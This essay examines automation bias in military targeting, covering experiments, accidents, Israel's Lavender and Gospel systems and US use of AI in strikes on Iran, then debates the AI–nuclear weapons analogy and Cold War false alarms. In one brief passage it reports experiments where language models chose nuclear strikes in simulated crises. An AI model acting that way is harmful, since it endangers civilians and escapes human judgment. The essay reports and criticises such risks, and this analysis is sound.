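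The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A headquarters could create the same problem by accident if approving a target takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation. A commander adds to the pressure to approve by asking every morning how many targets the staff has approved, but never how many it has rejected.

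Better software can also make its reviewers worse at catching errors. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has just approved 300 correct targets has little reason to study the next one closely. Suppose an upgrade cut the number of wrong targets from 100 to 20, but reviewers then caught only 20% of them instead of 90%. The number of wrong targets getting through would rise from 10 to 16.

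### Two accidents without machine learning

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The crew seem to have misread the system more than they distrusted it. Kahn and colleagues therefore simplify a little when they treat the case as algorithm aversion, in which the crew, under extreme stress, replaced Aegis's correct identification of an airliner with their own wrong judgment.

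The Patriot accidents of 2003 are closer to automation bias. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the Patriot's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification had both failed, and operators routinely defaulted to the automated settings. The crews had the authority to hold fire, but their organisation had taught them to rely on the automated system.

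Neither the Aegis nor the Patriot used machine learning, so the problem is much older than today's AI. It also has no simple remedy. Trusting the machine less might have saved the three airmen, but it would not have helped the passengers on Flight 655. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly dismissed a computer's warning of a nuclear attack in 1983, had to judge whether that particular warning was false.

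### What the experiments measured

In the largest experiment on this question in a military setting, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, in 2022. Each person looked at partly hidden pictures of aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones. In most of the real rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the person could switch to it. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

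People who knew the least about AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge of AI made people overconfident.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. Even with no time limit, the average respondent got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The switching rate also includes people who switched to the right answer, so it measures how much people relied on the AI, not whether they relied on it too much.

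In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. The AI was right in about half the trials, so these figures understate how often people followed it when it was wrong. After adjustment for differences such as age and skill, the estimated rates when the AI was wrong are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

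Both groups also appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but much of that may come from how the researchers counted. They say the analysis covers advice that contradicted a person's first answer. However, 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, with AI advice in 44% of rounds. That makes about 520 trials with advice, and the analysis includes 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The 8.3% also does not mean that cadets caught the other 91.7% of the AI's errors, because some cadets probably made the same mistake as the AI and kept their answer.

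The difference between cadets and civilians is more convincing, although its cause is unclear. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the cadets' greater skill at the task (they got 77% of practice rounds right, against 52% for civilians). Training may explain it, but so may the three years between the surveys or the fact that the cadets were all American. An army would want its officers to give more weight to advice from a well-tested source, and the cadets did. They switched nearly twice as often when the advice came from one (8.5% against 4.6%), while the civilians hardly distinguished between well-tested and less-tested sources.

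The study closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by the Israeli legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues. They built a replica of a decision-support system in real military use and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

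It is still the best evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a targeting machine. But an officer could approve fewer AI-generated targets than those chosen by humans and still fail to spot errors, rejecting correct targets and approving mistaken ones. An explanation that makes officers more willing to accept the software's advice is an improvement only if the advice is good.

In Australia, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed trainee officers video clips of a person approaching friendly troops and asked them to shoot or hold fire (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). Some clips had labels like those vision software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no significant difference to the decisions of the first 54 trainees. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear, so they blurred them and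 tested 27 new trainees, but again found no significant effect. A sample of 27 is only big enough to detect a large effect. The trainees could also see the person, whereas an officer reviewing a name on a list usually cannot.

### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case of soldiers working from such lists. According to IEMed (2025), the Israeli army used a system called Gospel to help create profiles of fixed targets, such as buildings, and one called Lavender for people. The NZ Herald reports that Lavender gives each person a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. It also reports that an intelligence analyst vets each AI recommendation, and a senior officer places those that pass in a target bank. A former military leader who worked on the systems said the software could cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

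The magazine +972 published a very different account, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence personnel. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary, *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*, the army used Lavender to select more than 30,000 targets with minimal human input. Personnel reportedly ignored a false positive rate of 10% and attacked alleged militants in their homes with unguided bombs. If that rate means that one in ten people on the list did not belong there, the list contained about 3,000 errors. The number of those people whom the army attacked is not public.

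A reader comment on Schneier's post quotes *Black Box Warfare*, which mentions reports that operators approved targets in as little as 20 seconds. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cites claims that the check took less than a minute, and suggests the likely reasons were a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue.

The Israeli army rejected the +972 account. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the percentage scores. A legal scholar quoted by AFCEA defends Gospel on similar grounds, as a decision-support tool whose recommendations commanders are free to disregard. Commanders probably did have that freedom, but we can't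 infer from it how often they used it.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute the results to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. This would clear the analysts of automation bias, but someone with a wrong score would be no better off. A commander's decision that a score of, say, 70 is high enough affects thousands of people, and the analyst who later checks each name has much less influence. The Hoover Institution has published an argument for looking at human control more widely, across a weapon's whole life from design and testing to use. This approach helps to establish who is responsible for a mistake, but it does less to prevent the mistake when the weapon is used.

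The reports from Gaza do not necessarily contradict the Israeli experiment. Study participants have no commander demanding more targets and have not already worked through a hundred that night. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, not with individual judgment. An experiment on individuals would not detect such an organisational fault.

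A perfect catch rate would not solve every problem either. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and armies have often left such targets alone because they could not find or strike them all. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. At that rate the system would find over 18,000 a year, and an army that struck them all could cause far more destruction without breaking the law. He presents this as a theoretical argument without data, and admits that an army with deep enmity towards its opponent might do the same without AI, up to the limits of its staff. He and a co-author have explored stricter rules for such strikes, such as presuming them illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold.

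### The war with Iran

The United States struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran in 2026, or one every 86 seconds. The military used Claude with Maven to find and prioritise targets, according to a Georgia Tech article (2026) that draws on The Washington Post. The pace alone does not show that people reviewed the targets badly, since planners had probably prepared many of them long before the war. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, say that Maven gave senior commanders information for their decisions in minutes instead of the hours or days it had once taken.

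Maven also saves a great deal of labour. Before the war, 20 people in an American army corps used it to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had needed more than 2,000. But some of those 2,000 people were presumably in a position to notice when something was wrong.

Early in the war, the United States mistakenly struck a school in the city of Minab, beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried in June 2026, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the school was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Neither report establishes that AI chose the school, ranked it as a target or failed to flag it. The military was using AI in its targeting at the time,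 so AI may have played a role, but old data can mislead a human analyst just as easily. If the data was the cause, a recent picture of the site would have helped a reviewer most.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The same Bloomberg report revealed that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to strike. It says that humans currently initiate actions, but predicts a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply any.

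When Bloomberg asked about the document, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not contradict the doctrine, which describes a possible future rather than current practice. But "critical operational decisions" is vague, and might mean approving a campaign or each target. Another official told NOTUS that Directive 3000.09 keeps a human operator in the loop, although the directive does not require this. A Senate defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not define that phrase.

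The change from approving strikes to monitoring them could matter a great deal, because an attack would then continue even if the person overseeing it fell behind. In the example of the 1,000 targets, a reviewer has to approve each strike, so falling behind delays the attack. A monitor would have to notice each of the 100 errors and step in before the weapon arrives.

Kahn and colleagues' experiments with cadets tested whether people follow wrong advice, but could not test whether they fail to act when a system gives no alert. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) cites older, less encouraging experiments by psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues. People with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid did not point out, and followed its advice even when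 other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

### Does trust correct itself?

Horowitz is fairly optimistic about the long run. He proposes that trust in a new technology goes through a three-stage life cycle. At first, people expect too much of it, and automation bias is most likely. In the second stage, which he calls a trust gap, accidents and disappointments make people trust the technology too little, even as it improves. In the third, calibration, experience brings their expectations into line with what the technology can do.

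Horowitz has historical examples for parts of this cycle. The Patriot deaths fit the first stage. For the second, he cites Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to the better breech-loaders available, and a survey, now almost a decade old, in which soldiers who called in air support preferred a piloted plane to a drone with the same capabilities. But these examples involve different technologies, and none shows one group of users going through all three stages. He calls his graph of the cycle notional and notes that some products, such as DVD players, never went through a period of hype. He also accepts that accidents can set adoption back.

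The nine-country survey partly supports his argument, since people with the most AI background seemed better calibrated. But it found a different order from his, with the people who knew least being the most averse to AI and over-trust appearing among those who knew a little more. The survey also compared different people at one moment, so it could not show how anyone's trust changes with experience.

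To test the life cycle, researchers would have to follow the same units for several years and compare how often they accept a system's advice with how often it is right. If the life cycle is real, acceptance should start too high, fall too low after some failures, and then settle near the right level. Studying several systems would help, because a single one could fit the pattern by chance.

Calibration may also be harder with AI than it was with rifles. A breech-loader worked the same way from one year to the next, but an AI system can change with every update. Officers who have learned where one version fails may be wrong about the next. If a new version fails less often, they will also get less practice at catching its mistakes. Horowitz proposes training and education as a remedy, and the West Point results give that some support.

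### When AI advice could reduce harm

People made terrible targeting mistakes long before AI. Horowitz notes that tired, angry or undertrained people make deadly errors, and in the interview he recommends asking what did the job before and how well. An AI system that is wrong 10% of the time is an improvement if the analysts it replaces were wrong 20% of the time. RUSI accepts that machine learning could in theory let analysts combine many reports into a more rigorous picture of a target.

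AI could also check targets that people have chosen. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI might help to fix targeting problems, for instance by automatically comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. This seems like one of the best uses of the technology. A program can check every target on a list against fresh information without fatigue, and a false alarm takes someone only a few minutes to review. The checks would be less useful if staff came to treat the lack of a flag as proof that a target was safe to strike.

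AI can lower the error rate and still increase the number of errors. Suppose analysts working by hand propose 100 targets, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 90% of the errors. The reviewer approves 82 targets, of which 2 (2.4%) are wrong. If an AI system proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, an equally good reviewer approves 910, of which 10 (1.1%) are wrong. The share of strikes that are wrong falls by more than half, but their number rises fivefold. Which matters more depends partly on whether the extra strikes shorten the war or replace cruder attacks, such as shelling a whole district.

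Armies could settle much of this with records they probably already keep. For each proposed target, investigators would need to know what the software recommended, what the reviewer could see, how long the review took and what the reviewer decided. They would then have to find out what was really at the site, including for a sample of rejected targets, and do the same for targets that people had found without AI. Checking the sites would be the hard part, especially in enemy-held territory, and an army has little incentive to publish the results.

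The catch rate is easier to measure. Airport security services test their screeners by inserting fake images of weapons among the X-rays of real bags. An army could do the same in exercises by adding targets it knows are wrong to the reviewers' lists. It could give some reviewers 20 seconds and others ten minutes, show some of them fresh photographs the software had not used, and repeat the test at the end of a night shift.

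## Who compares military AI with nuclear weapons, and for what purpose?

The claim that AI resembles nuclear weapons is hard to check, partly because people make it for different reasons. Diplomats have used it to call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. A defence company has used it to call for more AI weapons, and AI executives have used it to call for limits on chip sales or for new regulators. These groups draw on different parts of nuclear history, and by "AI" they may mean a drone, a chip or a machine more intelligent than any person.

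### Two Oppenheimer moments

On 29 April 2024 Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, told a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna that this was the "Oppenheimer moment" of our generation. J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the secret laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and said two years after Hiroshima that the physicists involved had "known sin". Schallenberg wanted governments to agree on rules while they still could, so that people would keep deciding who lives and dies. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law*, 144 states attended. The closing summary, quoted in Dawn, also used the phrase and warned of geopolitical tensions leading "a major scientific breakthrough down a very dangerous path".

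The comparison was not new. In 2015 AI researchers had ranked autonomous weapons with gunpowder and nuclear arms in an open letter.

It is unclear when the "Oppenheimer moment" for autonomous weapons began or when it will end. The bombing of Hiroshima, three weeks after the first nuclear test, made it clear that a new kind of weapon existed. Autonomous weapons have no such date. The Harpy is about thirty years old, and *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes* (Tirone, 2024) reported from Vienna that algorithms and drones were already helping military planners. A year later, *A Oppenheimer Moment* (2025), a session at the Internet Governance Forum, still used the phrase to call for regulation.

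Nine months before the Vienna conference, Alexander Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, had used the same phrase to argue for building AI weapons. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp (2023) accepted that the technology was dangerous and wanted limits on its ability to connect itself to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control. But he thought halting development would be a mistake, because America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about military technology. He cited as a precedent Albert Einstein's 1939 letter urging President Roosevelt to explore building an atomic bomb. Karp acknowledges in the essay that Palantir sells software for selecting targets.

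The history supports him less than he suggests. Einstein feared a German bomb, but Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt one on an industrial scale, and the Americans did not learn this until late 1944. Someone who thinks countries race against rivals they have misjudged could cite the same letter.

In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of Karp's later book, which repeated the line about theatrical debates. The summary also declared that "The atomic age is ending", DW reports, and that the next era of deterrence will rest on AI, according to Fortune (2026). Saying that AI will succeed nuclear weapons is a much stronger claim than saying that it resembles them. For that to be true, AI weapons would have to frighten a nuclear-armed state about as much as nuclear weapons do now.

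### Manhattan Projects and head starts

People who want governments to spend more on AI usually cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, as a precedent. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) the top recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress*. The commission defines AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. It asked for multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for a priority rating that would put the AI industry's orders ahead of others. The proposal resembles the Manhattan Project in scale and urgency, but the Manhattan Project was a secret government programme to make one product, while the commission wants to pay private companies to make something with thousands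 of uses.

President Trump made a similar comparison on 24 November 2025 in the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order to speed up science with AI. He called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The comparison has an institutional basis, since the Department of Energy, which runs the mission, grew out of the Manhattan Project and still has its laboratories. But the order lists fields such as biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors, and does not mention autonomous weapons. It also makes the work "subject to available appropriations", while funding limits barely constrained the Manhattan Project.

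CSIS argues that the country that built the first nuclear weapon held the strategic advantage for a generation, and predicts that the first to build the software that directs autonomous warfare will hold a comparable advantage.

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, although the United States kept a large lead in numbers for much longer. The lead in software could be shorter than that monopoly. CSIS reports that Russian theorists identified Ukraine's Delta system as a clear advantage, and that Moscow urgently began building an equivalent called Svod while its drone units adopted another system, Glaz/Groza. CSIS could answer that none of these systems yet runs the whole kill chain by itself, but Russia saw the software working and set out to copy it during the same war.

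CSIS also compares the software with the nuclear arsenal to argue that the government should own it, because something so important should not depend on a chief executive's decisions. This argument is similar to Emil Michael's complaint about Anthropic. It requires only that losing access to AI in a war would be intolerable, not that AI be as destructive as a nuclear weapon.

### Chips and regulators

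On 20 January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei objected to the Trump administration's move to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to China. In an interview at Davos, he said this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected the comparison in a talk at Stanford. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* quotes him as saying that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips, and that he recommends them to his family but does not recommend atomic bombs to anybody.

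Huang is right that a chip is not a bomb, but most of those billion people presumably own something like a gaming card, while Amodei was talking about data centre chips. A fairer version of Amodei's argument would compare the chips with uranium-enrichment centrifuges, which aren't bombs either and can also make fuel for power stations. One reader's comment on the article likened a chip to 0.001% of an atomic bomb factory. Even this version assumes that a country could use enough of the chips to make something comparable to a bomb, and that assumption needs evidence. Both men have a commercial interest in the answer, since Nvidia wants to sell the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would buy them.

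Others use nuclear institutions as models for overseeing AI. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and two colleagues proposed an international oversight body for superintelligence similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Klyman and Piliero note in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar proposal for AI, and that Altman also suggested an AI version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

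The IAEA checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates nuclear power plants. Neither polices the arsenals of the nuclear powers, so an AI agency closely modeled on either would not cover most military AI in the United States, China and Russia.

### Which AI do they mean?

The kind of AI varies as much as the purpose.

| Speaker | Date | Kind of AI | Nuclear precedent | Conclusion |
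|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karp | July 2023 | Language models, then military software | Einstein's letter | Build AI weapons |
| Altman and colleagues | 2023 | Superintelligence | The IAEA | Create an international overseer |
| Schallenberg | April 2024 | Autonomous weapons | Oppenheimer | Agree on rules |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | November 2024 | AGI | The Manhattan Project | Fund a race |
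| Trump | November 2025 | AI for science | The Manhattan Project | Pool laboratories and data |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Chips for advanced AI | Arming North Korea | Stop the sales |
| CSIS | 2026 | Software that directs drones | The early American lead | Build it first |

Only Schallenberg and CSIS focus mainly on weapons. Amodei's worry is much broader, and he explains it in an essay published within a week of the Davos interview. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the essay's central idea as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", machines with Nobel Prize-level ability in many fields that could produce anything from words to weapons systems.

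Some writers switch between military AI and AI more broadly partway through. Karp begins with the language model GPT-4 and its solution for stacking nine eggs, a laptop and a bottle, and ends by urging engineers to build weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) do the reverse in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They criticize AI researchers for concentrating on superintelligence and neglecting military uses, but their "prominent example" of arms control for military AI is a scheme proposed with superintelligence in mind, in which countries sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

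Evidence about one kind of AI often does not apply to another. The Harpy has flown for decades without threatening civilisation, but its record is not evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence. We also can't use the danger of superintelligence to estimate how often a small vision model on a drone will mistake a tractor for a howitzer. Limits on data centre chips might slow the training of the largest models but have little effect on that drone, whose model can run on a much cheaper chip.

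The speed of change differs too. Iskander Rehman, writing about superintelligence for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that general technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread through society, while the atomic bomb's effects were immediate and visible. But a single military product can spread faster than electricity, as small attack drones did in Ukraine.

The three subjects are linked. The US military used Claude, a general model, with Maven to find targets in Iran, and a more capable model might design better drones or write their software. But anyone who draws a conclusion about weapons from evidence about general AI has to explain how the evidence applies.

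### What scholars have taken from nuclear history

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University in Sweden reviewed 43 scholarly works that take lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works, using terms such as "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace" together with "artificial intelligence", and then followed up their references. Each work had to focus on AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain.

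She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations. She also excluded arguments for extending existing agreements or law to particular uses of AI, such as AI-enabled weapons or military decision support.

These choices exclude much of the debate over autonomous weapons because it is about how existing law applies to them, although the review does cover proposals for new arms control agreements on military AI. The review probably also under-represents critics of the nuclear analogy, because someone who thinks the analogy is useless has little reason to write a detailed study of nuclear history. It is therefore not surprising that most of the included works find some use for it.

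Hatz sorts them into four problem areas:

- *The early development of a powerful technology.* Scholars study the years around 1945, and disagree about secrecy. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leo Szilard had at best limited success in persuading colleagues to keep fission research secret. Toby Ord stresses that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project anyway. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy can do harm, by damaging deliberation and trust.
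- *International security and strategy.* This includes work on races and deterrence. Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation with rivals on nuclear safety, and found that sharing complex technology takes much more trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.
- *International institutions and agreements.* Many proposals start from the IAEA, though most authors also stress its limits as a model.
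- *Domestic safety regulation.* Here the precedent is mostly nuclear power, with its regulators, liability rules and reports of near-accidents, and has little to do with bombs.

Critics of nuclear-inspired proposals often object that the technologies are too different. Hatz replies that the analogy serves three purposes even if the technologies are not closely alike: it supplies concepts, offers cautionary lessons, and widens the range of policies people will consider.

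Her argument works well for concepts. Most scholars she reviewed reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition in general, because AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy. But they accept that an arms race could develop in its military uses, and the nuclear term helped them to state the difference. Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of a nuclear race with that of a patent race. In their model, spending on safety could sometimes increase the risk, by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. A borrowed word can also mislead, because it brings assumptions with it. If a general calls a drone swarm a "deterrent", listeners may assume that the enemy knows about it and that it would survive an attack, because both are true of missile submarines.

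Cautionary lessons from nuclear history also apply fairly well to AI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues infer that rivals will object to any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. That inference depends more on how governments behave than on how bombs work. A difference between the two technologies can even strengthen a lesson. Ord argues that key ideas about AI would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos, and most AI companies are probably easier to spy on.

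Hatz also counts it as a lesson when a comparison shows that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is true, but one can see without studying nuclear history that software is hard to inspect.

The comparison requires the least similarity between AI and nuclear weapons when its purpose is to widen the range of policies people consider. The physicist Niels Bohr raised international control of atomic energy with Churchill and Roosevelt, so it is not absurd to discuss something as drastic for AI. However, Zaidi and Dafoe say people were open to such ideas in those years because of the bomb's spectacular impact and a sense of international crisis, so anyone who predicts similar openness for AI is assuming a similar shock.

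Differences between AI and nuclear weapons can invalidate the analogy when someone uses it to make a forecast or copy a policy. CSIS's forecast of a long lead is wrong if rivals can copy the software in months. A ban on chip sales achieves little if the buyer can make equally good chips, and an inspection agency is no use if its inspectors cannot tell a permitted system from a forbidden one. Hatz accepts that direct copying requires close similarity. But most politicians and executives who compare AI with nuclear weapons are making forecasts or copying policies, so her defence of the analogy applies better to the scholars than to them.

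Even if military AI closely resembled nuclear weapons, the comparison would have another problem. Ord, like Zaidi and Dafoe, points out that the nuclear age has happened only once. Nobody can test whether it was the treaties or luck that kept the Cold War from turning nuclear.

### How to test a historical analogy

In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials reasoned about Vietnam in 1965. They compared the war there with the Korean War, the Munich agreement of 1938 and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. Khong argues that officials used these comparisons to work out what was at stake and which options would succeed, not just to embellish speeches. He also argues that they tended to choose comparisons for superficial resemblances and to keep them when others pointed out the flaws.

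In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard, recommended listing the similarities and differences between the past and present situations before relying on an analogy. The next step is to ask which of them the conclusion depends on.

In both Korea and Vietnam, a communist north was fighting an American-backed south. George Ball, a senior State Department official who opposed escalation, pointed out that South Korea had had a stable government and that the United States had fought there under a UN mandate. The success of the proposal to save South Vietnam with American troops depended heavily on whether it had a government that could hold the country together, so the difference in stability should have outweighed any number of geographic similarities.

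Klyman and Piliero list ten features that AI shares with nuclear weapons, including catastrophic risk, great-power rivalry and the danger of miscalculation, and ten that belong only to AI, including private leadership, open availability and falling cost. The equal totals don't matter, because the same feature can be decisive for one conclusion and irrelevant to another. Falling cost, for example, matters a great deal to a plan to stop AI from spreading but very little to whether Washington and Beijing should talk. Klyman and Piliero mostly reason this way too. They reject copying the controls used to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but keep the precedent of talks between superpowers because the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the computing power for advanced AI.

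Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, make the most explicit case for relying on nuclear precedents for military AI. They argue that the existential risks are comparable, that the Cold War provides the longest record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements, and that AI researchers already have intuitions about nuclear deterrence.

Their best reason is the record of agreements, which shows that enemies can limit weapons they both fear. However, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Familiarity makes the argument easier to follow but isn't evidence that it is right.

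Fujimoto and Benz's comparison of risks is their weakest, because it assumes much of what they need to show. Several of their worst cases, including experiments in which language models chose nuclear strikes in simulated crises, are dangerous because the AI has nuclear weapons to use. These cases are reasons to worry about AI in nuclear command, but they do not show that a drone swarm or a targeting program without nuclear weapons would be comparably destructive. Fujimoto and Benz also write that replacing "nuclear weapons" with "AI" in their short history of the Cold War would give a similar story. But that history includes a count of warheads and a secure second strike, and neither has an obvious counterpart in AI.

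Six features decide most of the conclusions that people draw from the comparison:

- Destructive power. One nuclear weapon can destroy a city. Amodei's remark about North Korea, and any claim that AI could replace nuclear deterrence, depend on how much harm AI weapons could do and how many it would take.
- Visibility. American aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive samples on paper filters. A country can only respond to a rival's lead, or be deterred by its weapons, if it has some idea that they exist.
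- Inputs. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make. Export limits work best when a weapon needs an excludable input, a material or component that suppliers can withhold.
- Frequency of use. Countries have used nuclear weapons in war on two days, both in August 1945. How often armies use a weapon affects how much they learn about its failures, and whether a taboo against it can form.
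- Developers. Governments built the bomb and owned it from the start. If private companies lead, a government that signs an agreement also has to make them comply.
- Verifiability, meaning whether the parties to an agreement can check that the others comply. Inspectors can count missiles and measure radiation from warheads. A treaty on autonomous weapons would need some equivalent, or would have to work without one.

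## What has automation done in nuclear forces, and what would AI change?

Nuclear forces have relied on automation since the 1960s. Their record is direct evidence of what happens when machines help people decide whether to launch, and it is relevant even if AI does not resemble nuclear weapons. Computers in the United States and the Soviet Union have falsely reported attacks, and each time people found the mistake before anyone launched. AI might make such mistakes rarer, but that would be very hard to prove because there is no data from a real nuclear missile attack.

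### Four false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air-defence headquarters in Colorado, showed a large Soviet missile attack because somebody had loaded a training tape into a computer that was in live use. Fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, though without President Carter on board. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, learned that none had detected a missile, and called off the alert within minutes.

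A failing 46-cent chip caused two false alarms in June 1980. Early on 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines, then 200, then none. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors had detected nothing. The false alarm recurred three days later. Engineers found that a communications device constantly sent test messages giving the number of incoming missiles as zero, and that the chip sometimes turned a zero into a two.

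Former CIA director Robert Gates wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning reporting 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was about to wake the president when another call cancelled the alarm. The faulty chip seems more likely to have caused this alarm than the training tape, to which people usually attribute it. The training tape alarm came in the middle of the morning in Washington, and 2,200 is the sort of number the chip would have produced.

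Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that received data from Oko, a Soviet satellite network. The satellites watched American missile fields for the heat of a launch. Oko reported one missile, then four more, and Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He later explained that a country starting a nuclear war would not do it with five missiles, since hundreds of Soviet missiles would survive to retaliate. He also did not fully trust the system, because it was new. Ground radars showed nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because missiles from America would not yet have come over the horizon. He reported a malfunction. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

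Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may slightly overstate the risk, because Petrov could not launch anything and the officers above him could have waited for radar confirmation. However, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, relations with Washington were terrible, and his superiors would have had very little time to decide.

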